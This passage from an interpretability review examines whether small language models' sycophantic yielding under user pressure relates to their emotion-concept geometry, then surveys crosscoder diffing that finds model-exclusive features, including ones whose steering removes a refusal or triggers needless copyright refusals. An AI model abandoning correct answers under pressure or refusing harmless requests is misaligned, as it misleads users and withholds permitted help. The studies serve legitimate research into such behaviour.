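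Jeong's results give no sign that a model's flip rate on opinions predicts its flip rate on facts. Gemma 2 gives up its opinion in every scenario but mostly resists false premises, whereas Qwen 3 never gives up its opinion and is the worst at resisting false premises. Across the nine instruct models, the correlation between flip rate and false-premise score is only about 0.07. This evidence is limited, because nine models are again very few and a false premise hidden in a task isn't the same as open pushback.

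Which of two models holds out longer can depend on the kind of pressure. Hong and colleagues tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In debates where each model had to defend an assigned position, Llama 3.1 8B held out for 2.44 turns on average and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 0.83. But when the user kept pressing a false assumption in the original question, Qwen held out longer, at 1.93 turns to Llama's 1.45. Both models are larger relatives of those in Jeong's pair.

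Two tests of whether models change their opinions under pressure can also disagree. In *MTI*, Gemma 2 9B changed its position in every scenario and Llama 3.1 8B in half of them. In Hong and colleagues' debates, Gemma held out longer than Llama, for 3.25 turns. Hong and colleagues told each model which side to defend, repeated the same bare disagreement every time and used GPT-4o as the judge. *MTI* let the models choose their own positions, escalated the pressure and detected changes of position with keywords. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

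Scores also depend on the system prompt. When Hong and colleagues had the models reason as a person called Andrew, Qwen 2.5 7B's average in the debates rose from 0.83 turns to 4.02 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 2.44 to 4.56. The gap between them shrank from 1.61 turns to 0.54. Jeong tested each model with only one prompt, so the contrast between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B might also shrink with a different one.

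Yielding on facts and yielding on opinions may be the same thing internally in some models but not in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to recognize one kind of yielding and tested them on the other. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on opinions scored 0.87 on facts, and one trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.70 and 0.61, although probes scored above 0.9 on the kind of yielding they were trained on. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed differences between the two sets of conversations could account for some of the drop. But in a model like this Llama, a factual flip rate and an opinion flip rate may well reflect different mechanisms.

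### What a second facet adds

If a single general level of compliance raised both the flip rate and the format score, the model that gave in more often would also follow formatting instructions better. A *crossed* profile, in which each model scores higher than the other on one facet, rules out such a single level if both differences are real. The reasoning resembles Schmidt and Biafora's proof about two measures that move in opposite directions, but applies to two models instead of two conditions.

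The difference in format scores between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 could easily be chance, so the pair is weak evidence against a general compliance level. *MTI* contains a better example. Qwen 3 8B scores well above SmolLM2 on format (0.947 against 0.681), but SmolLM2 flips in seven of ten scenarios and Qwen 3 8B flips in none (*p* = 0.003).

Even a well-established crossed profile can have a single cause, if that cause raises one score and lowers the other. For Jeong's pair, that cause could be general ability. When the disputed answer is correct, a more capable model should give in less and also follow formatting instructions better. Llama 3.2 does both, and it has twice as many parameters as Qwen 2.5. In Hong and colleagues' tests of false assumptions, larger versions of Qwen 2.5 held out longer, for 1.93 turns at 7 billion parameters, 2.31 at 14 billion and 2.35 at 72 billion. Jeong found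 no relationship between size and flip rate in *MTI*, but those flips concern opinions, where no answer is correct. So Llama 3.2 may simply be better at both tasks, and the two models may look opposed only because both facets are called "compliance".

Crossed pairs are also common. If two facets are independent, a model that scores higher on one is equally likely to score higher or lower on the other, so half of all pairs that differ on both facets will be crossed. The nine instruct models in *MTI* form 36 pairs, of which 31 differ on both facets. Of those 31, 15 are crossed, about as many as there would be if the format scores were pure noise. With four independent facets, seven in eight pairs would be crossed on at least one pair of facets. A researcher who can choose among several models and facets will therefore almost always find a crossed pair, and choosing the most extreme one will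 tend to exaggerate the contrast on each facet.

Larger tests can establish a crossed profile much more firmly. Pulipaka and colleagues used 390 scenarios to measure how often models yield to users' unsupported views, and another 110 to measure how often they ignore or misdescribe users' feelings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the first set and 5.5% of the second, while xAI's Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% and 26.4%. The differences between the two models on both sets are far too large to be due to chance.

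In the same experiment, a system prompt was enough to reverse such a profile. When instructed to prioritize accuracy, Gemini failed only 7.4% of the first set but 41.8% of the second. It then yielded less than Grok did by default and neglected feelings more. Its weights had not changed, so even a large behavioural contrast on two facets doesn't require two different networks.

A pair doesn't need to be crossed to be useful for comparing representations. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B have flip rates of 1.00 and 0.00, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons. Even allowing for all 36 pairs that Jeong could have picked, the probability stays below 0.001. The two models are also similar in size and have similar format scores, 0.901 and 0.947, so a general difference in following instructions is unlikely to explain the gap. A match between their arrangements of emotion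 concepts would be stronger evidence than a match between those of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. However, Jeong's emotion dataset includes neither Gemma 2 9B nor Qwen 3 8B. It includes three other instruct models from the *MTI* table (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and SmolLM2 1.7B), but their flip rates are all between 0.50 and 0.70, too close to count as opposed.

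## Comparing how two opposed models arrange emotion concepts

Jeong chose Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B from a dataset that covers six families of small models, each in a base and an instruct version: Gemma-3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong put all twelve models through the same procedure, so differences between them can't come from the method.

### From passages to 210 distances

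The 21 concepts are 20 emotions, including afraid, angry, calm, exasperated, guilty, hostile and loving, plus "neutral". Jeong's passages describe each emotion in the third person, and the model processes them without generating any text. The script averages and centres the last-token vectors at every layer, but the 210 distances come from one chosen layer per model.

It is unclear how many passages each vector is based on. Jeong's methods section mentions several per emotion, but an appendix mentions 21 labelled passages, which would be one each. An earlier paper with the same 20 emotions, Jeong (2026), *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used three per emotion. An independent emotion classifier gave the intended label for only 27 of those 60 passages: 14 of 15 for basic emotions such as anger, but 13 of 45 for subtler ones. Jeong plausibly blames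 the classifier, which has only seven categories, but most of the subtler passages still lack independent evidence that they convey the right emotion. If a "brooding" passage really conveys sadness, every model may place brooding next to sad, and their agreement would come from the mislabelled passage rather than from how they represent brooding.

Jeong chooses the layer where the mean cosine between the 21 centred vectors is lowest, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there. This is layer 15 of 28 for Qwen and layer 11 of 28 for Llama. But centring makes that mean a poor measure of separation. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the dot products of every vector with every vector, including itself, also sum to zero. If all 21 vectors have length 1, their products with themselves total 21, so the 420 products between different vectors must total −21. The mean of those 420 is −0.05 whether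 the emotions point in many directions or form three tight bundles 120 degrees apart. The mean cosine can rise above −0.05 only if the vectors differ in length, so the rule mostly favours layers where the lengths are similar.

The effect of layer choice probably depends on the model. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) compared the emotion geometry at each of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers with the geometry at layer 31. The similarity averaged 0.999 for layers 27 to 34 but only about 0.9 for layers 12 to 21. If small models show a similar pattern, comparing Qwen at 54% of its depth with Llama at 39% could noticeably lower the correlation between them, even if both models develop the same geometry by their final layers.

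### An ordinary correlation

The RDM correlation between the two opposed models, Qwen and Llama, is 0.813. Jeong compares this with all ten pairs among five instruct models, leaving out Gemma-3 1B. Those correlations range from 0.742, for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, to 0.919, for the two Llamas, with a mean of 0.834. The opposed models therefore arrange emotion concepts about as similarly as a typical pair does.

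The correlation of 0.813 is slightly below the mean of the ten pairs, although Jeong twice describes it as slightly above. It is also the lowest of the three correlations among models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, which range from 0.813 to 0.842. These differences are far too small to suggest that opposed behaviour goes with a different geometry.

The title of the figure showing the two RDMs includes a *p*-value of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, although Jeong explains in the text why such a value would be invalid. Each emotion contributes to 20 of the 210 distances, so the distances aren't independent. Even a valid *p*-value of this kind would only be evidence against the two geometries being completely unrelated, which nobody had proposed.

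The mean correlation also depends on which models are included. Gemma-3 1B's instruct version correlates with the other five instruct models at only 0.527 to 0.625, and including it would lower the mean to 0.75 across 15 pairs. Jeong leaves Gemma out mainly because its cosines seem unreliable, but also marks ρ = 0.7 in one figure as the threshold for inclusion in the group. If the correlations helped decide which models to include, that choice partly explains why the correlations within the group are high.

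Qwen and Llama arrange the 21 emotions somewhat differently, so Jeong's description of their geometries as "nearly identical" is too strong. Their rankings of the distances have a correlation of 0.813, which means one ranking accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the other. On the same passages, each of the five models has a correlation of 0.918 to 0.985 with its own base version. It is unknown whether any of the difference between Qwen and Llama has to do with giving in to users.

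### What it would take to show that the geometry is the same

Failing to find an unusual difference in one pair doesn't show that opposed models have the same geometry. The comparison still needs a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that two identical geometries could reach given measurement error. A model produces practically the same activations each time it processes the same passage, so most of the error comes from the choice of passages. Researchers could estimate the ceiling by writing two separate sets of passages and, for each model, correlating the RDM from one set with the RDM from the other. If that correlation were only 0.80 for both Qwen and Llama, a correlation of 0.80 between Qwen on one set and Llama on the other would be as high as anyone could expect.

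The two models have to process different sets of passages for this comparison. When both process the same passages, as in Jeong's study, any oddity in a passage affects both RDMs and can raise the correlation between them.

A permutation test would replace the invalid *p*-value. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend one for every measure of representational similarity. Applied here, it means shuffling the 21 emotion labels in one model, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this *K* times. The *p*-value is

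*p* = (1 + number of shuffled correlations at least as high as the real one) / (*K* + 1).

If none of 9,999 shuffles reached 0.813, *p* would be 0.0001. Gröger and colleagues also warn against comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match, because the maximum of many chance similarities is high, and it is higher in deeper models. Jeong avoids this by choosing each model's layer without reference to the other model.

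Gröger and colleagues' own results are a reason to look beyond a single overall correlation. They revisited earlier findings that image and language models grow more alike as they get larger. After they corrected for chance, most of that trend disappeared from measures of overall geometry, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. For 21 emotions, researchers could check how many of each emotion's three nearest neighbours two models share. The overlap expected by chance is 3/20, or 15%. A difference confined to the neighbours of "hostile" would be easy to see in this comparison, but it would barely change a correlation over 210 distances.

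Shuffling emotion labels tests only whether two models' geometries are related. To test whether opposed behaviour makes a difference, researchers need many models. Ten models that yield and ten that hold firm would form 100 opposed pairs and 90 pairs of models that behave alike. Because the pairs share models, researchers should run the permutation test by shuffling the labels "yielding" and "firm" among the 20 models, not among the pairs. Both groups should also come from the same model families, since related models have similar geometries whatever their behaviour.

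Claiming that the geometry is the same requires an *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter, which researchers set before looking at the data. For example, they might choose a difference of 0.05 in average ρ between opposed pairs and pairs that behave alike. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A single pair can't provide such an interval, and even the value 0.813 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.85 if all 210 distances were independent, and from about 0.59 to 0.92 if there were effectively only 21 independent observations, one per emotion. The wider interval includes the values for all ten of Jeong's pairs.

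### What the 21 vectors leave out

The toy model showed that Jeong's "downstream" conclusion doesn't follow. In real models, the difference could also lie in other directions at the same layer. The 21 centred vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 20 dimensions. The RDMs therefore contain no information about at least 1,516 of the 1,536 dimensions in Qwen's residual stream and 3,052 of the 3,072 in Llama's. For example, a direction that encodes whether the user has offered any evidence, or whether the model's earlier answer was correct, could be strong at layer 11 in Llama and weak at layer 15 in Qwen.

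None of the 21 vectors represents yielding, deference or attention to formatting. Emotions are at least a reasonable place to look for the causes of yielding, because one of the five objections in *MTI*'s pressure test is emotional. But there is no obvious reason why a model that often fails to follow a formatting instruction, such as to write exactly three sentences, should place "gloomy" further from "sad". The second facet broadens the behavioural contrast without making the test of emotion geometry stricter.

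The passages also involve no user and no disagreement. Jeong didn't record activations during the pressure test, so the study doesn't measure either model's internal state when Qwen gives up a correct answer and Llama keeps it. The result does show that this pair's difference in behaviour doesn't come with an unusually large rearrangement of these 21 emotions, as measured with these passages. Jeong acknowledges that a single pair can't show that behavioural differences never appear in emotion geometry.

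### Does the geometry follow the flip rates?

If emotion geometry reflected how readily models give in, pairs with a larger gap in flip rate should have lower correlations. Jeong gives individual correlations for three pairs of instruct models whose flip rates are also available:

| Pair | Flip rates | Gap | RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.813 |
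| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.919 |

Llama 3.1's flip rate is exactly halfway between those of Qwen and Llama 3.2. But of all ten correlations, its correlation with Qwen is the lowest and its correlation with Llama 3.2 is the highest. Model family explains these numbers much better than behaviour does. The two Llamas come from the same company and are closely related, although one has 2.7 times as many parameters as the other.

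Both gaps of 0.3 are only a rough guide, because Llama 3.1's flip rate comes from the opinion test in Jeong's *MTI*, while the other two flip rates come from the factual test.

The SmolLM2 results support the same conclusion, with the same reservation. Its flip rate in *MTI* is 0.70, which is 0.1 below Qwen's and 0.5 above Llama 3.2's. The flip rates of the three pairs of small models therefore differ by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, but the pairs' correlations are all within 0.03 of each other.

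Jeong has released the RDMs, so running the same flip test on all five models would allow a check across all ten pairs. The check would be weak, because five flip rates can be assigned to five models in only 120 ways, which means a permutation test could not give a *p*-value below 0.008.

### One model, several geometries

All of these correlations depend on a procedure in which models process ready-made text. Jeong also had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write stories about 20 of the emotions, and took the vectors from activations recorded during the writing. Each correlation below compares two RDMs from the same model:

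| What differs between the two RDMs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Settings used for writing stories | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The arrangement of emotion vectors is far more similar between two different models given the same passages than between different extraction procedures applied to one model. If researchers had extracted Qwen's vectors one way and Llama's another, they could easily have found almost no correlation and might have attributed that to the models' opposed behaviour.

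However, the low numbers don't show that each model has several unrelated emotion geometries. Jeong calls the comparison of reading and writing a clean test of the method, but other things differ too. The reading vectors come from the last token at the chosen layer, with the mean of all emotions as the baseline. The writing vectors come from the midpoint of the story at the middle layer, with neutral stories as the baseline. A different baseline alone can change every cosine, because it moves the origin the angles are measured from.

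The comparison of settings changes eight things at once, including the prompts, story length, layer and token. One version uses a single prompt and one randomly sampled story per emotion. A vector from one story may reflect its plot as much as its emotion, so a correlation near zero could be mostly noise. The other version nominally has 50 stories per emotion, ten from each of five templates. But it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt normally gives the same story. Only about five of the 50 stories would then be distinct. A noise ceiling for each version would show how much of the disagreement comes from the settings.

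Jeong also describes one of the versions incorrectly. The text defines it as the 8-bit condition, but then the second and third rows of the table would be the same comparison, and their values differ. A figure caption defines it as a 16-bit condition with different settings, which fits the values in the table.

Results for the opposed pair may well depend on whether the emotion vectors are extracted while the models read or while they write. In the earlier extraction paper, Jeong measured the average cosine between emotion vectors, where lower values mean better separation. This average varied little when models read passages (0.596 to 0.668 across eight models) but more when they wrote stories (0.357 to 0.633 across seven). Jeong suggests that reading captures something fairly fixed about how models process text, while writing also captures how actively a model uses its emotion representations.

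Jeong compared Qwen and Llama using only vectors taken while the models read text, the procedure under which models differ least on this measure. Jeong did this to keep role-play out of the vectors, which is sensible for comparing concepts. But models give in or hold firm while writing a reply, so comparing vectors taken during writing would be closer to that behaviour.

### When every cosine is high

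Cosines have their own weakness because of *anisotropy*, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever the input. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes activations as concentrating in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." At the chosen layers, the average was 0.49 for Mistral's instruct version, 0.63 for Llama 3.2, 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B.

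Raw cosine similarity can be high even between concepts with different meanings. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares activations for the same emotion and for different emotions across two sets of texts. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.956 for the same emotion and 0.958 for different ones. Of the four models tested, only the instruct version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a large gap, with averages of 0.887 for the same emotion and 0.780 for different ones. These figures are rough because the study used four short texts per domain.

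Centring removes much of the problem. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Two difficulties can remain:

- **Rounding.** If the shared part is hundreds of times larger than the differences between emotions, 16-bit numbers may be too coarse to record those differences accurately.
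- **Dominant dimensions.** *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) attributes anisotropy mainly to a few "rogue dimensions" with very large values and high variance. Centring can't remove the variance. The vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98 even though they are opposite on the first dimension.

The RDM of Gemma-3 1B's base version correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the eleven other models, including 0.19 with its own instruct version. Jeong reasonably treats this as a failure of measurement, not as evidence of an unusual emotion geometry. Part of the failure may be numerical. From about layer 12 of 26, the calculations for this model stopped producing valid numbers in fp16, the 16-bit format Jeong used. Hollowell had the same problem with Gemma 2 27B and switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range. In a spot check,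 the resulting emotion vectors had average cosines above 0.9999 with 32-bit ones. Repeating the Gemma-3 measurements in bfloat16 would show how much of the anomaly is due to fp16.

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from every entry in a model's RDM and dividing by the standard deviation. This can't work, because it preserves the order of the distances and so doesn't change the Spearman correlation with any other RDM. For example, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.5 turns the toy model's distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6 into 0.2, 1.8 and 3.0, which are in the same order. The Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because it already adjusts for each variable's mean and spread.

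An effective correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are calculated. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude by finding the directions that explain half the variance in activations on neutral text, then removing those directions from every emotion vector. Hollowell did the same for Gemma 2 27B, which removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors and raised the correlation between their main direction and human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is from 0.68 to 0.72. However, the correction could remove too much. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* argues that the dominant directions may partly reflect a useful compression of the data. It therefore makes sense to report results with and without the correction.

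Jeong reports only uncorrected results and suggests treating models with anisotropy above 0.95 as unreliable. Qwen's anisotropy of 0.85 is below that threshold, but no model in the dataset falls between 0.854 and 0.982, so the data can't show where cosine similarities stop being trustworthy. Correcting the vectors could raise or lower the opposed pair's correlation.

### Shared geometry in other studies

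Other studies from 2026 support the broad finding that different models arrange emotions similarly, although none of them selected models for opposed behaviour. The largest is Hollowell's replication of the work on Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories following the original design, and Hollowell ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In Gemma, the two largest directions of variation among the 171 emotion vectors explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, compared with about 27% and 14% in Claude.

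The first direction correlated with human ratings of *valence*, meaning how pleasant an emotion is, at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The second correlated with ratings of *arousal*, or how activated a person feels, at 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. But Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, because the correlation depends on the layer and on the number of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Jeong's set has only 21 emotions, so it may not reliably show how models separate agitated emotions from calm ones, a distinction that could matter when a user becomes hostile.

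van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked at two smaller instruct models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At their best layers, the main direction correlated with valence at 0.76 and 0.83, about as strongly as in Claude. However, the models reached these values at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and then collapsed. Two models can therefore look alike when researchers compare each at its best layer and quite different when they compare them at the same relative depth.

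van der Ben and colleagues also used two sets of stories, one written by each model. With the stories from Gemma, the correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With those from Apertus, it never exceeded 0.21 in either. So for arousal, the source of the stories mattered more than which model processed them.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six basic emotions from three models that process both text and images, using seven sources of stories and pictures. The median similarity between emotion geometries was 0.95 when two models processed the same source, but 0.66 when one model processed two different sources. With one collection of face photographs, for instance, all three models placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to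 anger, while with the other sources they more often paired disgust with anger. Six emotions give only 15 distances, so individual values are noisy, but the same contrast appears with a second similarity measure (0.99 and 0.90).

The correlation of 0.813 is hard to interpret because Qwen and Llama processed the same passages. Part of their agreement may come from the passages rather than from any general way of arranging emotions. If the passages largely determine the geometry, a difference between the models is also harder to detect.

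Xing and colleagues also used a stricter test. They fitted a rotation that maps five emotion vectors from one model onto their counterparts in another, then checked how well it predicted the sixth. Between two of the models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.31, compared with about zero for random vectors. The correspondence is modest, partly because five vectors are very few for fitting a rotation in thousands of dimensions. With Jeong's data, researchers could fit the rotation on 20 emotions and predict the remaining one. Repeating this for each emotion would show whether Qwen and Llama represent particular emotions, such as "hostile" or "calm", differently.

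Some of the shared geometry is already present in the static embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with before the model takes the surrounding words into account. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the stories for each emotion, and the resulting geometry had a similarity of 0.88 to the geometry at layer 31. Words that tend to accompany an emotion are apparently enough to produce this similarity, since a check of 300 stories found none that named their emotion. Arousal was again the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 in the static embeddings.

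The same baseline would be easy to calculate for Qwen and Llama by averaging the static embeddings of every token in Jeong's passages and correlating the two models' RDMs. If that correlation were also about 0.8, the match between the models could reflect little more than a shared vocabulary, which they would have even though one yields and the other holds firm.

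## Searching two models for features that only one of them has

Comparing 21 emotions can reveal only differences that involve those emotions. If two models behave differently because of some other concept, researchers may not know to look for it. They can instead break both models' activations down into thousands of parts and look for parts that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) did this for two pairs of models and found several parts that control behaviours that differ between the models.

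### One dictionary for two models

An activation vector mixes many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network designed to separate them. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, and its weight on a token is the feature's activation. If a feature is active only on words such as "Peruvian" and "Danish", it probably represents nationality. The dictionary can have far more features than the residual stream has dimensions because few are active at once.

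Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder*, which can learn one dictionary for two models. Both models process the same text. Each feature has a single activation per token, *fᵢ*, but two directions, *dᵢ*ᴬ in model A and *dᵢ*ᴮ in model B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard loss, averaged over the text, as

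*L* = ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ* (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖).

Here *x*ᴬ is model A's activation vector and *x̂*ᴬ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The first two terms penalize reconstruction errors, and the last penalizes using many features at once. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If ‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ / (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖) is about 0.5, the models share the feature, and if it is close to 1, the feature is nearly exclusive to A.

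This loss favours shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 in each model that has it and adds a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then improves the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. An exclusive feature would have to reduce the error by 5 to match the shared one, which matters when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive features therefore tend to combine several unrelated concepts. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no clear meaning.

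### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. If we call these sets *I*ᴬ, *I*ᴮ and *I*ˢ, the loss is

*L* = ‖*x*ᴬ − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*ᴮ‖² + α*L*ₐᵤₓ,

where the first sum runs over *I*ᴬ and *I*ˢ and the second over *I*ᴮ and *I*ˢ. Errors in rebuilding one model's activations have no effect on the other model's reserved features, so those features are under no pressure to become shared. Instead of the penalty with λ, the DFC keeps only the strongest activations, about 200 per token. The extra term *L*ₐᵤₓ, with a weight α of 0.03, trains features that have stopped activating to explain whatever the active ones miss.

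The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. For each pair of models, they trained a DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, and 5% of them, about 6,550, were reserved for each model.

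Models divide text into tokens differently, so their activations can't always be paired token by token. If "1989" is one token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other, the procedure extends the shorter piece until the two texts match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. In a test of 1,000 texts, this worked for 99%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The DFC found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. The artificial data may be easier than real activations because the same linear map plus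 a constant converts every shared concept in one simulated model into its counterpart in the other.

### What the exclusive features do

The researchers tested the features by steering at every token. At a strength of 1, they added the feature at the highest activation it had reached in the training data, and negative strengths suppressed it. These are the clearest results:

| Feature | Model | Suppressed | Amplified |
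|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives | Qwen3 8B | Describes the 1989 Tiananmen protests instead of refusing | Defends the government's actions |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No clear effect | Asserts American superiority |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS 20B | Attempts to write the requested text, mostly inventing it | Raises copyright concerns about harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe |
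| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B | Criticizes government policy more | Praises government policy more |

For each feature, the researchers steered the model on 30 prompts and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. The effects were strong in the model that had the feature, but steering the other model with the feature's counterpart had almost no effect. The two political features in the first pair were also specific to their countries. When the researchers strongly amplified Llama's feature and asked the model to describe China, it described the United States.

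Suppressing a feature is a better test than amplifying it of whether the feature explains how a model normally behaves. Qwen refuses to discuss Tiananmen by default, and suppressing its feature removes the refusal, so the feature plausibly contributes to it. Llama's default answers about the United States are fairly balanced, and suppressing its feature changes little. Amplifying that feature can make Llama produce nationalistic text, but this doesn't show that the feature makes Llama's ordinary answers different from Qwen's.

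The copyright result is notable because the researchers hadn't known about this difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features. But some of the answers produced under suppression required a strength of −4, and the text became much less coherent as suppression increased. The DeepSeek result is a weaker replication than it looks, since that model is a close relative of Qwen3 8B. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that the method can't show whether developers trained these behaviours in deliberately or the models picked them up from their data.

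Results vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, reserving 5% of features per model in three runs, 3% in one and 1% in another. All five had a feature for Communist Party alignment, and four had one for American exceptionalism. Features for narrower topics were less consistent. Chinese lending to developing countries appeared in three runs, Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each, and the origins of COVID-19 in only one. In one run, the description of the Communist Party feature was broader, covering communist and authoritarian governments in general.

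### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

By design, a DFC gives a reserved feature a direction in only one model. To test whether the other model really lacks the feature, the researchers trained a separate stitching map between the models, as Almudévar and Ortega did, and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The *exclusivity score* is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5.

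All the features in the table scored 5. Among features with interpretable steering effects, more of the DFC's reserved features scored 5 than of the standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features per model. The standard crosscoder also had a feature for authoritarian governments, with a focus on China, but it ranked 1,898th for exclusivity, so a researcher who checked only the top 500 would have missed it.

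However, a score of 5 doesn't mean that the models differ in an important way. A random sample with this score includes features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models surely represent all four concepts somehow. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" applies to the representation, not the concept. For example, Qwen has a direction for Communist Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still be able to describe the party's positions accurately.

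Even that narrower claim depends on the quality of the stitching map. In one example with a score of 5, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating resort, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". This may show only that the translation failed, not that Qwen lacks a direction for floating islands.

The translation formula also wrongly adds the stitching map's constant term to every direction. A map between activations needs this constant, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels. If the researchers' code follows the formula, every translated feature carries the same unwanted offset. That could explain why Qwen produced the same phrase for an unrelated feature about legal language. The offset would also make some shared features look exclusive to one model.

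A more direct test would be to train a probe on Llama's activations to predict when a Qwen-exclusive feature is active on the same text. If the probe succeeded, Llama would have a linear representation of whatever activates the feature, even if steering along the translated direction did nothing.

### How the dictionary can create differences

The DFC reserves about 6,550 features for each model, however much the models differ. If real differences are too few to fill the reserved space, the extra loss term still pushes unused features to explain something. Two identical models could therefore end up with thousands of "exclusive" features each. Comparing a model with itself would show how many such features to expect by chance.

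The Llama and Qwen results suggest that many exclusive features are false positives. Among the reserved features, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had a description that reliably predicted where they activated. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, but most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Several of these topics appeared in both models' exclusive sets. For example, each model had its own feature for attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules, and both models refused such requests in similar ways.

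Such duplicates can arise even when the models encode a concept identically. A DFC can reconstruct both models' activations equally well with one shared feature for hacking or with one exclusive feature in each model. Sharing uses fewer of the roughly 200 feature activations available per token, but training may not find that solution. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that duplicates may also arise when one model has a single feature for something that the other spreads over several.

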